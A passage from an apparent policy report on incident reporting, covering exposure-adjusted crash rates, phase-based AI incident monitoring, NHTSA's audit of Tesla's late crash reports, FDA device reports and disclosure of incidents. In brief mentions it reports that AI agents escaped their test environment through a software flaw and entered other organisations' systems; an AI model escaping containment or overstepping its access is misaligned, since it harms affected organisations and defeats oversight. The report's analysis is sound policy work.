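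Even a complete count is a poor measure of risk without exposure, the amount of use during which the incidents happened. Suppose one company has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million. The second has a quarter as many crashes but 2.5 times the crash rate. The Standing General Order does not require companies to report their fleet size or the distance they drive, so NHTSA can't publish rates. Companies with good telemetry also learn of more crashes, so they may look worse for that reason alone.

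IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, but NHTSA kept the order as it was. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for reviewing individual crashes, which is a fair description of how it exposed the Zoox braking fault. To notice a slow rise in crashes, however, a regulator also has to know whether the company drove more. The information exists, since NHTSA made Cruise report its mileage as part of a settlement and California collects mileage from companies that test autonomous cars. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be a good time to add a mileage requirement.

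Exposure is harder to define for language models. A session may be a single question or several hours of work by an agent, and a provider could halve its incident rate per session by splitting each session in two. Breakouts would probably be better measured against the hours agents spend with access to outside systems, and harmful advice against the number of conversations.

### Comparing shares when exposure is unknown

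Drug regulators have long had a similar gap in their data, because they receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug. They use disproportionality tests, which compare the mix of reports for each drug instead of the number. For cars, such a test would show whether a particular kind of crash makes up an unusually large share of one system's reports.

| | Hit a stationary vehicle | Other crashes | Total |
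|---|---|---|---|
| Version under review | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All other systems | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Stationary vehicles feature in 40% of the reports on this version and 10% of the other reports. The proportional reporting ratio is therefore 4 (40% divided by 10%), with a 95% range of about 2.2 to 7.4. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.

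Mileage doesn't affect the ratio. If this version had driven twice as far, it would probably have had 16 such crashes out of 40, and the ratio would still be 4. A slowdown in reporting doesn't affect it either, provided all kinds of crash are delayed equally, so the test can work where the simple nowcast fails. But if collisions with stationary vehicles take longer to report than other crashes, the ratio for the latest months will be too low.

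The test can't detect a system that has become worse at everything, because the shares stay the same when every kind of crash doubles. A second fault can also hide the first. If the version under review also produced 30 extra reports of cars hitting it from behind, stationary vehicles would make up 8 reports out of 50, and the ratio would fall to 1.6, below the usual threshold. A high ratio may also reflect where the cars drive, since a fleet in a city centre passes more parked cars than one on motorways. The ratio is best used to choose which reports to read first.

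### Monitoring AI incidents in phases

In 2026, Abraham and colleagues proposed that authorities monitor AI incidents the way health agencies monitor epidemics, by judging which of six phases a problem has reached when they cannot determine its exact rate. During the Covid pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete counts and used phases to match their response to the situation.

| Phase | Pattern, relative to the amount of use |
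|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents on record, perhaps because nobody has detected any |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate that safeguards have not reduced |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and with less harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents, with working controls |

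Passive monitoring may be enough for the first two phases, while rapid expansion or an unmitigated endemic problem would call for investigators at once.

The researchers took cases from the AI Incident Database and corrected the monthly counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention. The delay correction resembles the nowcast above. They then used statistical methods to look for lasting changes in the adjusted series, and fixed rules to assign a phase based on its level and trend.

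The researchers also applied these rules to California's official collision reports for autonomous cars. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. After Cruise stopped driving in October 2023, its officially reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none, while its count in the database rose because the story was in the news.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The raw count was flat, while the rate per mile fell slightly. Chance could easily account for that fall, and some of the incidents happened outside California.

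For deepfakes, which have no official count, the researchers used 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025. They estimated exposure from the number of users who had starred eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and gave older stars less weight. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result depends a good deal on this estimate of exposure. Between February and September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, more than ever, but the adjusted risk was back near its long-term average because the number of stars had multiplied. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the measure of use had just grown faster than the incidents.

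Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't assign a phase and that panels of experts should do it using the statistics. As a demonstration, they read the database's reports on cars and identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points in California. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same team had already compared the database with official collision data. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mostly follow mileage, but a regulator looking for a faulty update can't assume that.

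The phases need work, since the car data filled only four of the six and the deepfake data only two. The severity ratings did not help, because none of the fatal crashes in the database had the highest rating.

The delay correction may also leave counts too low. For cars, it covers only the latest six months, on the basis that 95% of reports arrive within that time. But the curve the researchers fitted to the same delays implies that only a little over 80% do. If the curve is right, counts for the months just before that period are still about a sixth too low. For deepfakes, the correction multiplies the latest month's count by at most five, which assumes that at least 20% of reports have arrived. If only 10% have, the corrected count is still half the true one.

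Abraham and colleagues warn that a few months of artificially low counts could move a problem into a milder phase by mistake. The risk was small in their study of deepfakes, where the latest phase had lasted 43 months, but would be greater in live monitoring. They suggest lowering the phase only after a decline has lasted a set number of months.

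## Checking whether a company reports late

A nowcast becomes inaccurate when a company starts reporting more slowly without telling the regulator, so the regulator also has to check how fast each company reports. The report forms already contain most of the evidence for this check. NHTSA's audit of Tesla, which opened in August 2025, came from the agency's review of its files, and NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists no consumer complaints as a basis for the audit.

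### The steps of an audit

The auditor first collects three dates for each incident: when it happened, when the company became aware of it, and when the company reported it. The company supplies the awareness date itself, so the auditor should ask how the company learned of the incident and check the answer with its source. If the company learned through a lawsuit, for example, the court file will show when it received the papers.

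The auditor then calculates reporting delays for each company and severity level. The median and the share of reports past the deadline are better guides than the mean, which a few very old cases can skew. If a company takes longer to report crashes with injuries than crashes with minor damage, it may be afraid of lawsuits, or the worst crashes may have destroyed the equipment that sends the data.

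The auditor should leave out the newest incidents, as in a nowcast, because only the quick reports of them have arrived. To see a company's slowest reports, the auditor may have to look at incidents from a year or more ago.

The next thing to look for is a batch of late reports filed together. Suppose a carmaker's data link fails on 1 March, engineers repair it on 31 August, and the company files all the missed crashes on 10 September. The delay is 193 days for a crash on 1 March, 101 days for one on 1 June and 10 days for one on 31 August. On a chart of delay against crash date, the points fall on a straight line, with the delay shrinking by one day for each day later the crash happened. Unrelated lapses would hardly ever produce that line, so it is good evidence of a single cause that ended on a particular date.

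The forms can't reveal incidents that the company never reported. To find those, the auditor has to start from police files, court cases, insurance claims or news stories and look for each incident in the company's reports. Suppose the company reported 200 crashes last year, and the auditor finds 50 eligible crashes in police files, 40 of which the company had reported. This suggests that the company reported about 80% of its crashes and that the true total is about 250. With a sample of 50, the reported share could be anywhere from 66% to 90%. The estimate assumes that police are as likely to record the crashes the company didn't report as the ones it did.

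Only then should the auditor ask the company for the cause, because by this stage the dates will already favour some explanations over others.

| Cause | Event to awareness | Awareness to filing | How the company learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Long during the fault, shorter for incidents close to the repair | Short | Its own search of old data |
| Late awareness | Long and irregular | Short | Police, a lawsuit or a journalist |
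| Withholding | Short, according to internal records | Long, often ending when the incident becomes public | Its own data or staff, early on |

A company that withholds a report can enter a later awareness date to make it look as if it didn't know about the incident, so the auditor also needs internal messages and system logs. Checking dates doesn't help when a company reports on time but leaves out the important part, as Cruise did.

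Finally, the auditor checks that the repair worked. The company's own figures are a poor test for the first few months, since recent reports always look prompt. A fresh sample of incidents from outside records is a better test. If the company reported all 60 incidents in such a sample on time, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses the deadline in fewer than 5% of cases (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

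### The Tesla audit

NHTSA opened audit AQ25002 of Tesla's crash reporting on 19 August 2025. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. Most were due within one or five days. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis, and it blamed a data-collection problem that it says it has fixed.

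NHTSA probably numbers reports in the order they arrive, so the report numbers give a rough idea of how Tesla filed. Of the 123 reports, 65 fall within a stretch of 475 numbers that includes three runs of seven consecutive numbers. Another 13 fall within 17 consecutive numbers, more than 2,000 places earlier. Tesla therefore seems to have caught up on old crashes in at least two bursts, some time apart, which a single fault with a single repair would not obviously produce. But weekly filing would also produce short runs, so the numbers alone don't contradict Tesla's account.

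Anyone can extend this check using the months in NHTSA's public crash file. From the months alone, a crash in November 2023 that Tesla reported in June 2024 could have taken 184 to 242 days to report. That range is precise enough to show a delay of several months and to compare Tesla with other carmakers, but too imprecise to check a deadline of one or five days. An outsider could also plot the 123 reports and look for the straight line that a single fault would produce.

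The document does not give the total number of reports Tesla filed over the same period, so the 123 can't be expressed as a share of the total. It also does not give the date Tesla learned of each crash, which is when each deadline started.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing dates in a letter of 25 September 2025 and again in a revised letter of 10 October. For each listed report, Tesla had to give the date it first received notice of the crash, explain the delay, and describe what it was doing to prevent future delays. It also had to describe how it had identified reportable crashes since August 2021, including every change to the process, and list every outage that might have affected reporting.

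NHTSA was particularly interested in how Tesla had learned of the crashes. Where reports named the source as an "Internal Data Process Review", NHTSA asked what each employee had done in that review and when the first employee had been notified. Such a review would fit Tesla's explanation of a technical fault, since a company that repairs a data feed has to go back through what the feed missed. But in its October letter, NHTSA also asked about seven other categories of source, including a data privacy request, an engineering review, a verbal notification from an employee, and the NTSB. If an employee or another federal agency told Tesla about a crash, the broken feed explains why Tesla did not know earlier, but not any delay after Tesla was told.

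There may also have been more than one fault. Both letters mention preliminary information that communication modules in some cars had affected Tesla's receipt of crash data, while the questions about outages concern Tesla's own databases. In a footnote to the September letter, NHTSA excluded modules damaged in the crash itself from its question about the modules. The question therefore doesn't cover crashes severe enough to stop the car from sending data, the gap that Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA about in June 2026.

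In its September letter, NHTSA said it had received information alleging crashes with Tesla's driver assistance engaged that Tesla had learned of through customers' claims but might not have reported. It asked for a list of every such crash since August 2021, with the car, the date, any injuries and any lawsuits. In its October letter, NHTSA dropped that demand and asked how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data did not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered on 8 September, whether Tesla had finished reviewing its older data, and whether any source might still be incomplete.

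NHTSA did not explain the change. The October questions are easier to answer, and they could show whether Tesla wrongly requires its own data to confirm a crash before it files a report. But they can't show how many reports were missing, as the September list would have.

### Tesla's answers and the state of the audit

Tesla sent what it called an initial response on 21 November 2025, the day it was due. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold from the public "in perpetuity" everything it had marked confidential. It argued that the material would show competitors how its cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. Part of the request is reasonable, since the response contains vehicle identification numbers that could identify owners. It is harder to see what a competitor would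 gain from the start and end dates of an old outage, which an outsider would need to test Tesla's explanation.

The public therefore still has only the one-sentence explanation that NHTSA relayed when it opened the audit. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) still listed the audit among Tesla's open federal investigations at the end of April 2026, eight months after it began. It is still unclear whether the cause was a technical fault, late awareness, withholding or some mixture, and NHTSA has published nothing that accuses Tesla of hiding crashes on purpose.

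According to Claims Journal, companies that break the order's reporting rules face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. If NHTSA treated the 123 reports as one series of violations, the fine would reach the maximum once the reports averaged 41 days late. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports, so a fine near the maximum would break sharply with precedent.

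Going back through old records is slow. In a separate investigation, PE25012, Tesla told NHTSA that it had 8,313 records left to review by hand, at about 300 a day, and asked for five more weeks. For the detailed questions that followed, it expected to get through ten incidents a week. At that rate, a full account of 123 crashes would take about three months.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Tesla's repair worked. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 driver-assistance crashes in Tesla's reports for July 2026, the most for any month and up from 135 in March. The cars could have crashed more often, people could have used the software more, or Tesla's repaired system could now be catching crashes it used to miss. Without mileage or outside records, we can't distinguish between these explanations.

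Lambert also matched the four fatal crashes in the July reports to police and news accounts, because Tesla had blacked out its descriptions. One was a collision in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, on 12 July that killed three people. It was in the public file by 15 September, so Tesla had reported it within 65 days. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three further matches that November. These searches start from Tesla's reports, so they can only find crashes that Tesla reported. A check for missing reports has to start from an outside account of a crash, as NHTSA did when it asked about the crash in *The Independent*.

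### How one late report affected an investigation

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving software struck and killed a 71-year-old woman on a highway in Arizona. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, she had got out of her car to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. The case became part of an investigation into whether the software detects when its cameras can't see well and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the dates.

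| Date | Event | Days after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash | 0 |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports it to NHTSA | 212 |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility | 213 |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens an investigation, citing four crashes | 324 |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA moves the investigation to its second, more technical stage | 841 |

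The report came seven months after the crash, but NHTSA does not say when Tesla first heard of the crash, so the dates don't show that Tesla broke the rules. The police must have known about the crash at once, so an auditor who compared fatal crashes in police records with the reports on file could have noticed within weeks that Tesla's report was missing.

An earlier report might not have brought the update forward by seven months. The update began the day after the report, but one probably did not cause the other. Tesla may have learned the details of the crash in June and then done both. If it had known the details in December, it could have started the update then, whether or not it told NHTSA.

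The effect on NHTSA's own work is also uncertain. NHTSA opened an investigation 112 days after the report. At the same speed, a prompt report would have led to an investigation in about March 2024, but the four crashes that NHTSA cited may not all have happened by then, and it may have needed the others to see a pattern. It could also have acted on the single death, as it may for any grave event. Either way, the 212 days before the report were a quarter of the 841 days it took to reach the second stage. NHTSA was still collecting answers in August 2026, when its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of them.

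According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified by March 2026 if the cars had had it at the time. An earlier update could therefore have made a difference in roughly three of those nine at most. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or on which cars, and it planned to look at six newer crashes. It has not claimed that an earlier report would have prevented any of the crashes, and the published facts don't show that it would have.

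Missing reports may have harmed this investigation more than late ones did. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with the software engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Of the seven report numbers that NHTSA lists for the investigation, only one, 13781-7181, is also among the 123 in the audit. So the audit, which starts from reports that arrived late, would not by itself fill the gaps in the visibility investigation.

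### Late reports on medical devices

Medical device reports provide many more dates. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30 calendar days of becoming aware of them, or within five working days when urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) used that database in a cross-sectional study, *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, published in the *BMJ*. They took the first report manufacturers filed on each event between September 2019 and December 2022, about 4.4 million reports in all, and measured the time from the date the manufacturer learned of the event to the date the FDA received the report.

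| Time from awareness to the FDA | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

At least 13.5% of the reports were late. If every report without usable dates was also late, the figure would be 29%. Reports without usable dates therefore outnumber those known to be late, and a company that leaves a date blank can't be counted as late. A regulator could prevent this cheaply by automatically rejecting any form without valid dates.

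Two thirds of the late reports took more than six months, so they don't look like narrowly missed deadlines. Backlogs, mass re-examinations of old complaints or a change in what a company considers reportable would all produce delays of that length. It's impossible to tell from the dates which of these caused a delay. For example, a firm that decides in 2022 that a 2020 complaint was reportable will file two years late in good faith.

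Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so an auditor could explain most of the problem by questioning those three companies. They were not necessarily the least punctual, because a company can have more late reports simply by filing more reports. To compare companies, an auditor would need the share of each company's reports that were late as well as the number.

The medical study and the Tesla audit leave out opposite halves of the delay.

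| | Tesla audit | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Reports examined | 123 that NHTSA picked out | 4.4 million first reports |
| Delay measured | Crash to report | Awareness to report |
| Not known | When Tesla learned of each crash; the share of its reports that were late | How long manufacturers took to notice; dates for 15.5% of reports |
| Pattern | One batch, and others on a rolling basis | Concentrated in a few manufacturers |
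| Proven harm from the delay | None published | Not studied |

Neither NHTSA's audit nor the medical study identified a patient or driver whom an earlier report would have saved. Doing so for the medical devices would require a case-by-case study of what the FDA did when the late reports arrived, and whether it would have acted sooner if they had been on time.

### Adverse events involving AI-enabled devices

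Some devices in the FDA's database use AI, for instance to read scans or flag irregular heartbeats. Everhart and colleagues did not analyze them separately, so their figures can't show whether makers of AI-enabled devices report faster or slower than other device makers.

Reports about AI-enabled devices often don't show whether the AI was involved in the event. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 such reports for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that 108 (25%) were possibly related to the AI and that another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. A regulator that counted only the 108 might miss more than half of the relevant reports, while one that counted all 429 would include many problems unrelated to AI, such as loose cables and dead batteries.

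The reporting form itself can make lateness hard to check. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on roughly 950 devices and concluded that the FDA's system is not adequate for judging the safety of AI products. Its categories suit a part that breaks on a particular day, but they fit poorly when software gradually becomes less accurate because the patients at one hospital differ from those in its training data. No single misread scan need look like a malfunction, so there may be no date when the event happened or the company became aware of it, and therefore no reporting deadline.

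Recalls are a second source of evidence, because they record faults that a company has acknowledged. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events affecting 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was errors in diagnosis or measurement.

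If many faults appear in a device's first year, a report that is six months late arrives after half of that year has passed. This makes delay seem more harmful for AI-enabled devices than for a hip implant that wears out after ten years. That conclusion is inferred from the timing of recalls, and none of these studies shows that late reports delayed a recall.

Lateness would be easy to measure. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and an analyst could use their authorisation numbers to find the dates in MAUDE and repeat the calculation by Everhart and colleagues. Because there are so few reports per device, the result would probably be reliable only for AI-enabled devices as a group and for the few manufacturers with the most reports.

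## Passing reports on to the public and to other operators

In May 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Clute, Texas, at 104 miles per hour, killing its 23-year-old driver. Police called it a possible medical episode. Tesla told NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was "verified engaged", which no police statement or news story had mentioned, according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, found the entry in NHTSA's public file and matched it to local coverage. Other owners of the same car would probably want to know about the entry, though it does not show that the software caused the crash.

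Even a report that arrives on time helps only once someone acts on it. The authority has to pick it out from the others, investigate, and get the company to warn its customers or repair the fault. It also has to tell the public and other authorities. Any of these steps can take longer than the time allowed for filing the report.

### From the file to a warning

Triage means picking out the reports that matter. NHTSA says its crash form collects basic information, enough to identify the crashes that warrant follow-up. The agency seldom relies on these forms alone. In a letter questioning Tesla about Full Self-Driving cars that may have ignored traffic signals and lane markings, NHTSA cited 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports under the Standing General Order. The order covers only crashes, so when a car runs a red light without crashing, NHTSA will usually hear of it only from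 a driver or a witness.

Investigators then need information that isn't on any reporting form, such as the braking records NHTSA demanded from Zoox. If they find a safety defect, the carmaker must recall the vehicles, and a software fix can reach all of them within days.

AI agents have no equivalent of a recall. The provider can change or stop the model, but that does not help an organisation whose systems an agent has already entered, or others with the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena describe how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 through a previously unknown software flaw. Any other company that used the same software also needed to know about the flaw.

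### What each regime publishes

| Regime | What the public gets | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Almost every field of each crash report | Monthly |
| EU AI Act | No routine publication of individual reports | – |
| California, SB 53 | An anonymised summary that combines the incidents | Yearly, from 2027 |
| OpenAI's own framework | The company's account of each case | Within 6 or 12 business days, with no limit for complex cases |

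NHTSA publishes the most. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) says the agency sees no reason to keep the information secret, because police records and existing crash databases already contain most of what the form asks for. Before release, NHTSA removes personal details, the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

Monthly publication adds a further delay. The June 2025 file stopped in mid-May, and on that timetable a report becomes public one to two months after it arrives. Electrek once noticed that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from the file, and the crash appeared in the next release. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether the report was late, missing or waiting for publication. The order expires three years after NHTSA issued it in April 2025, so the file will stop growing in 2028 unless NHTSA's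 planned permanent rule is ready by then.

California's yearly summary will come too late to warn anyone. An incident from January could take a year to appear, and the summary would not name the company or the model. The legal threshold for reporting is also so high that the state may receive only one or two reports a year, and a summary of so few would either reveal who was involved or contain almost no information.

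Article 78 of the EU AI Act binds authorities to confidentiality, so outsiders depend on what the European Commission chooses to confirm. In the case of the German wiki, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report but did not say when.

### The three fields Tesla withholds

A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields of the crash form as confidential business information.

| Field | What an outsider can't determine without it |
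|---|---|
| Name of the software version | Whether the driver was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and whether crashes increased after an update |
| Whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions the system is built for | Whether the system failed in normal use or the driver was using it where it should not be used |
| Narrative | What the car did, who hit whom, and who was in control |

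NHTSA tells companies to request confidentiality only for the information that needs it, and warns that a request doesn't guarantee approval. But the agency says it keeps information covered by a properly filed request confidential until its chief counsel has ruled. A company that requests confidentiality for everything it submits can therefore keep all of it secret for as long as the ruling takes. A deadline for the ruling would remove much of the incentive to request too much.

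Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota have withheld almost none, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, partly because its customers probably use these systems more than other drivers do. Its policy therefore keeps about 85% of the industry's narratives from the public. NHTSA still sees the full reports and can use them to find defects, but the redactions prevent anyone else from checking whether it has missed one.

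The fields that remain public can mislead. Under NHTSA's 30-second rule, a system counts as engaged even if the driver switched it off before the impact, or tried to switch it on and failed. A reader can't tell from the engagement field whether the driver or the system was steering at impact.

Without the narratives of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, an analyst with only the public fields would have blamed the software for two crashes that happened while remote human operators were driving. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated cars that withheld every narrative. It then released all 17, covering crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports. In the public fields, the first crash looked like an automated car hitting a fixed object at 8 miles per hour and causing a minor injury. In fact,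 the car had stopped and would not move, and a remote operator had taken over, driven it up a kerb and hit a metal fence. Another remote operator drove into a construction barricade in January 2026.

The narratives also showed that Tesla was not to blame in many cases. In seven of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving. In six others, the software drove into a stationary object, such as a chain, an electrical pole or a parked tow truck, though one of these cars had just had a puncture. Electrek, which often criticises Tesla, concluded that openness from the start would have helped the company's reputation.

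### How journalists matched the filings to real crashes

Tesla's reports still show the city, the month, the model, the type of road, the speed before the crash and the time of day. Electrek's reporters convert the time to the local zone and look for a fatal crash in the news with the same place, time and vehicle. They accept a match only if no other crash that month fits. By 15 October 2026 they had confirmed nine matches. One was a crash in Moraine, Ohio, that killed a motorcyclist. Every news outlet had described the car only as a sedan.

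Two of the nine look alike. In Lake Mary, Florida, a Model 3 was stopped in an interstate lane when a lorry hit it from behind and killed its driver. Weeks later the same thing happened to another Model 3 driver in Mesa, Arizona. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged in both cars. The pair resembles the two hard stops that led NHTSA to investigate Zoox. An outsider can't tell whether the two crashes share a cause, because the file does not show whether the cars ran the same software or why they stopped. The drivers may have fallen ill, for example.

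Troopers in Florida said they could not explain why the car had stopped. They may have had Tesla's data and not published it, or they may never have received it. Electrek has asked the police agencies for their records to find out whether Tesla gave them any data and, if so, whether it was raw data or only Tesla's interpretation.

This kind of matching works for deaths because local newspapers cover them. Few cover the minor crashes that would reveal a pattern sooner, so journalists can't reconstruct those.

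### The case for secrecy

Tesla argues that publishing the details would harm it financially. When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the crash records, Tesla asked the judge to keep them sealed, saying the hardware and software versions would let competitors assess how well its systems perform (CBT News' *Tesla tries to bury the truth about Autopilot crashes*). NHTSA has said that Tesla requested the redactions and that federal law restricts what the agency can release, according to Business Insider.

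Tesla's argument is somewhat persuasive for the version names. A competitor that could count crashes by version would learn something about which updates worked, although without mileage it would learn much less than Tesla suggests. NHTSA could address the objection by replacing each version name with a fixed code. Outsiders could then see whether crashes cluster in one version without knowing which one, although competitors might guess some codes from the dates.

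The confidentiality argument is weaker for crash narratives, which other carmakers and robotaxi companies publish without obvious damage. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection, but objects to hiding the description of the crash, which researchers and the public need to understand how it happened.

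Privacy is a better reason for caution, but redacting the narrative does little to protect it. Electrek used the place, time and vehicle in the filings to identify people who had died. Their names were already in the news, but the same method could link survivors to crashes they had never discussed publicly. Rounding the crash time to the nearest few hours would protect people better, but it would make independent checks harder.

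Reports about AI agents can also contain details that an attacker could use. If OpenAI had publicly described the weakness in the Australian health portal on the first day, while the portal was still online, it would have put the portal at greater risk. But keeping the weakness from the portal's owner was no safer. The sensible order is to tell the owner at once, then other operators with the same weakness, then the public once the owner has repaired the fault or a fixed period has passed. Without a fixed period, a slow repair could postpone publication indefinitely.

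Readers will also compare the published raw incident counts without adjusting for miles driven. Withholding the incident narratives makes this worse, because readers then have only the counts.

### What reaches investors

Investors could be another audience for incident reports, since American companies with listed shares must tell them about important events. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Chincholikar and Chawla measured how often AI incidents appear in those disclosures. They tried to match each of the AI Incident Database's 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 with a listed American company. They excluded incidents involving private firms, foreign-listed companies and organisations they could not identify with confidence. That left 21 companies and 307 incidents, three quarters of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

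For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
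| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

An investor could trace only seven incidents (2.3%). The general language was often only loosely related to the incident, and it covered both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases.

Most of the seven incidents appeared in the filings because they led to financial losses or court cases. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. GM reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared in the filings, nor did any of the 57 errors by generative AI.

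The result holds up in some respects. Between 92.5% and 99.0% of incidents were still undisclosed when the analysis excluded the companies with the most incidents or searched a shorter or longer period. A second person independently coded a sample and disagreed about all three legal-consequence cases, so the true number of disclosures may be five rather than seven. Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures their search had missed. Only 20 of those incidents came from the large group with general language, so the miss rate in that group could still be as high as 14%. Even at that rate, about 85% of all the incidents would remain undisclosed.

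The seven cases are too few to show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often than milder ones. Two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 mildest appeared in filings, so the true difference could be large or zero.

The study doesn't show that companies broke the law or hid anything. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single chatbot error at Alphabet rarely meets that standard. Every incident in the sample had already been in the news, so investors could have learned of it there. The study can't count incidents that stayed inside a company, because its database relies on news coverage.

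Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, define material AI incidents. Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule requiring companies to report cyberattacks they judge to be material. Such a rule would help investors but do less for people at risk, because a test of financial importance can miss an incident that badly harms a few people but costs a large company little.

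### Sharing between companies and between authorities

AI developers already share some information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement that members of this industry body signed in March 2025. Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities such as hacking. They may use this information only to improve safety and security.

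The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements, although no outsider has confirmed this. Hugging Face, Services Australia and the German wiki, which AI agents harmed in 2026, are not members, so a warning shared only among the six would not have reached them. Public disclosure can reach such organisations. It also prompts other developers to look for the same failure, as OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to do. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share such lessons routinely and recommends that lawmakers ensure that they do.

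The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. That is a fair concern about early warnings and close calls, but any exemption would have to be narrow. Otherwise, a company could use the private channel to avoid telling the authorities about an incident it had to report anyway.

Authorities face legal barriers to sharing reports with each other. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws limit what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. Those assessments may contain the best early evidence of a threat to national security, and states seldom have the staff or authority to handle such threats. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A country such as Australia, which has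 no AI reporting law, could gain a lot from such an agreement, but only if the company had reported the incident to the EU.

Every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak and may expose the company to another regulator that can fine it. Authorities can reduce these risks by passing on a description of the weakness without the company's name, much as NASA does with pilots' reports. If an agent entered another organisation's system, however, that organisation needs to know whose agent it was to ask for the logs.

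### Staff and powers

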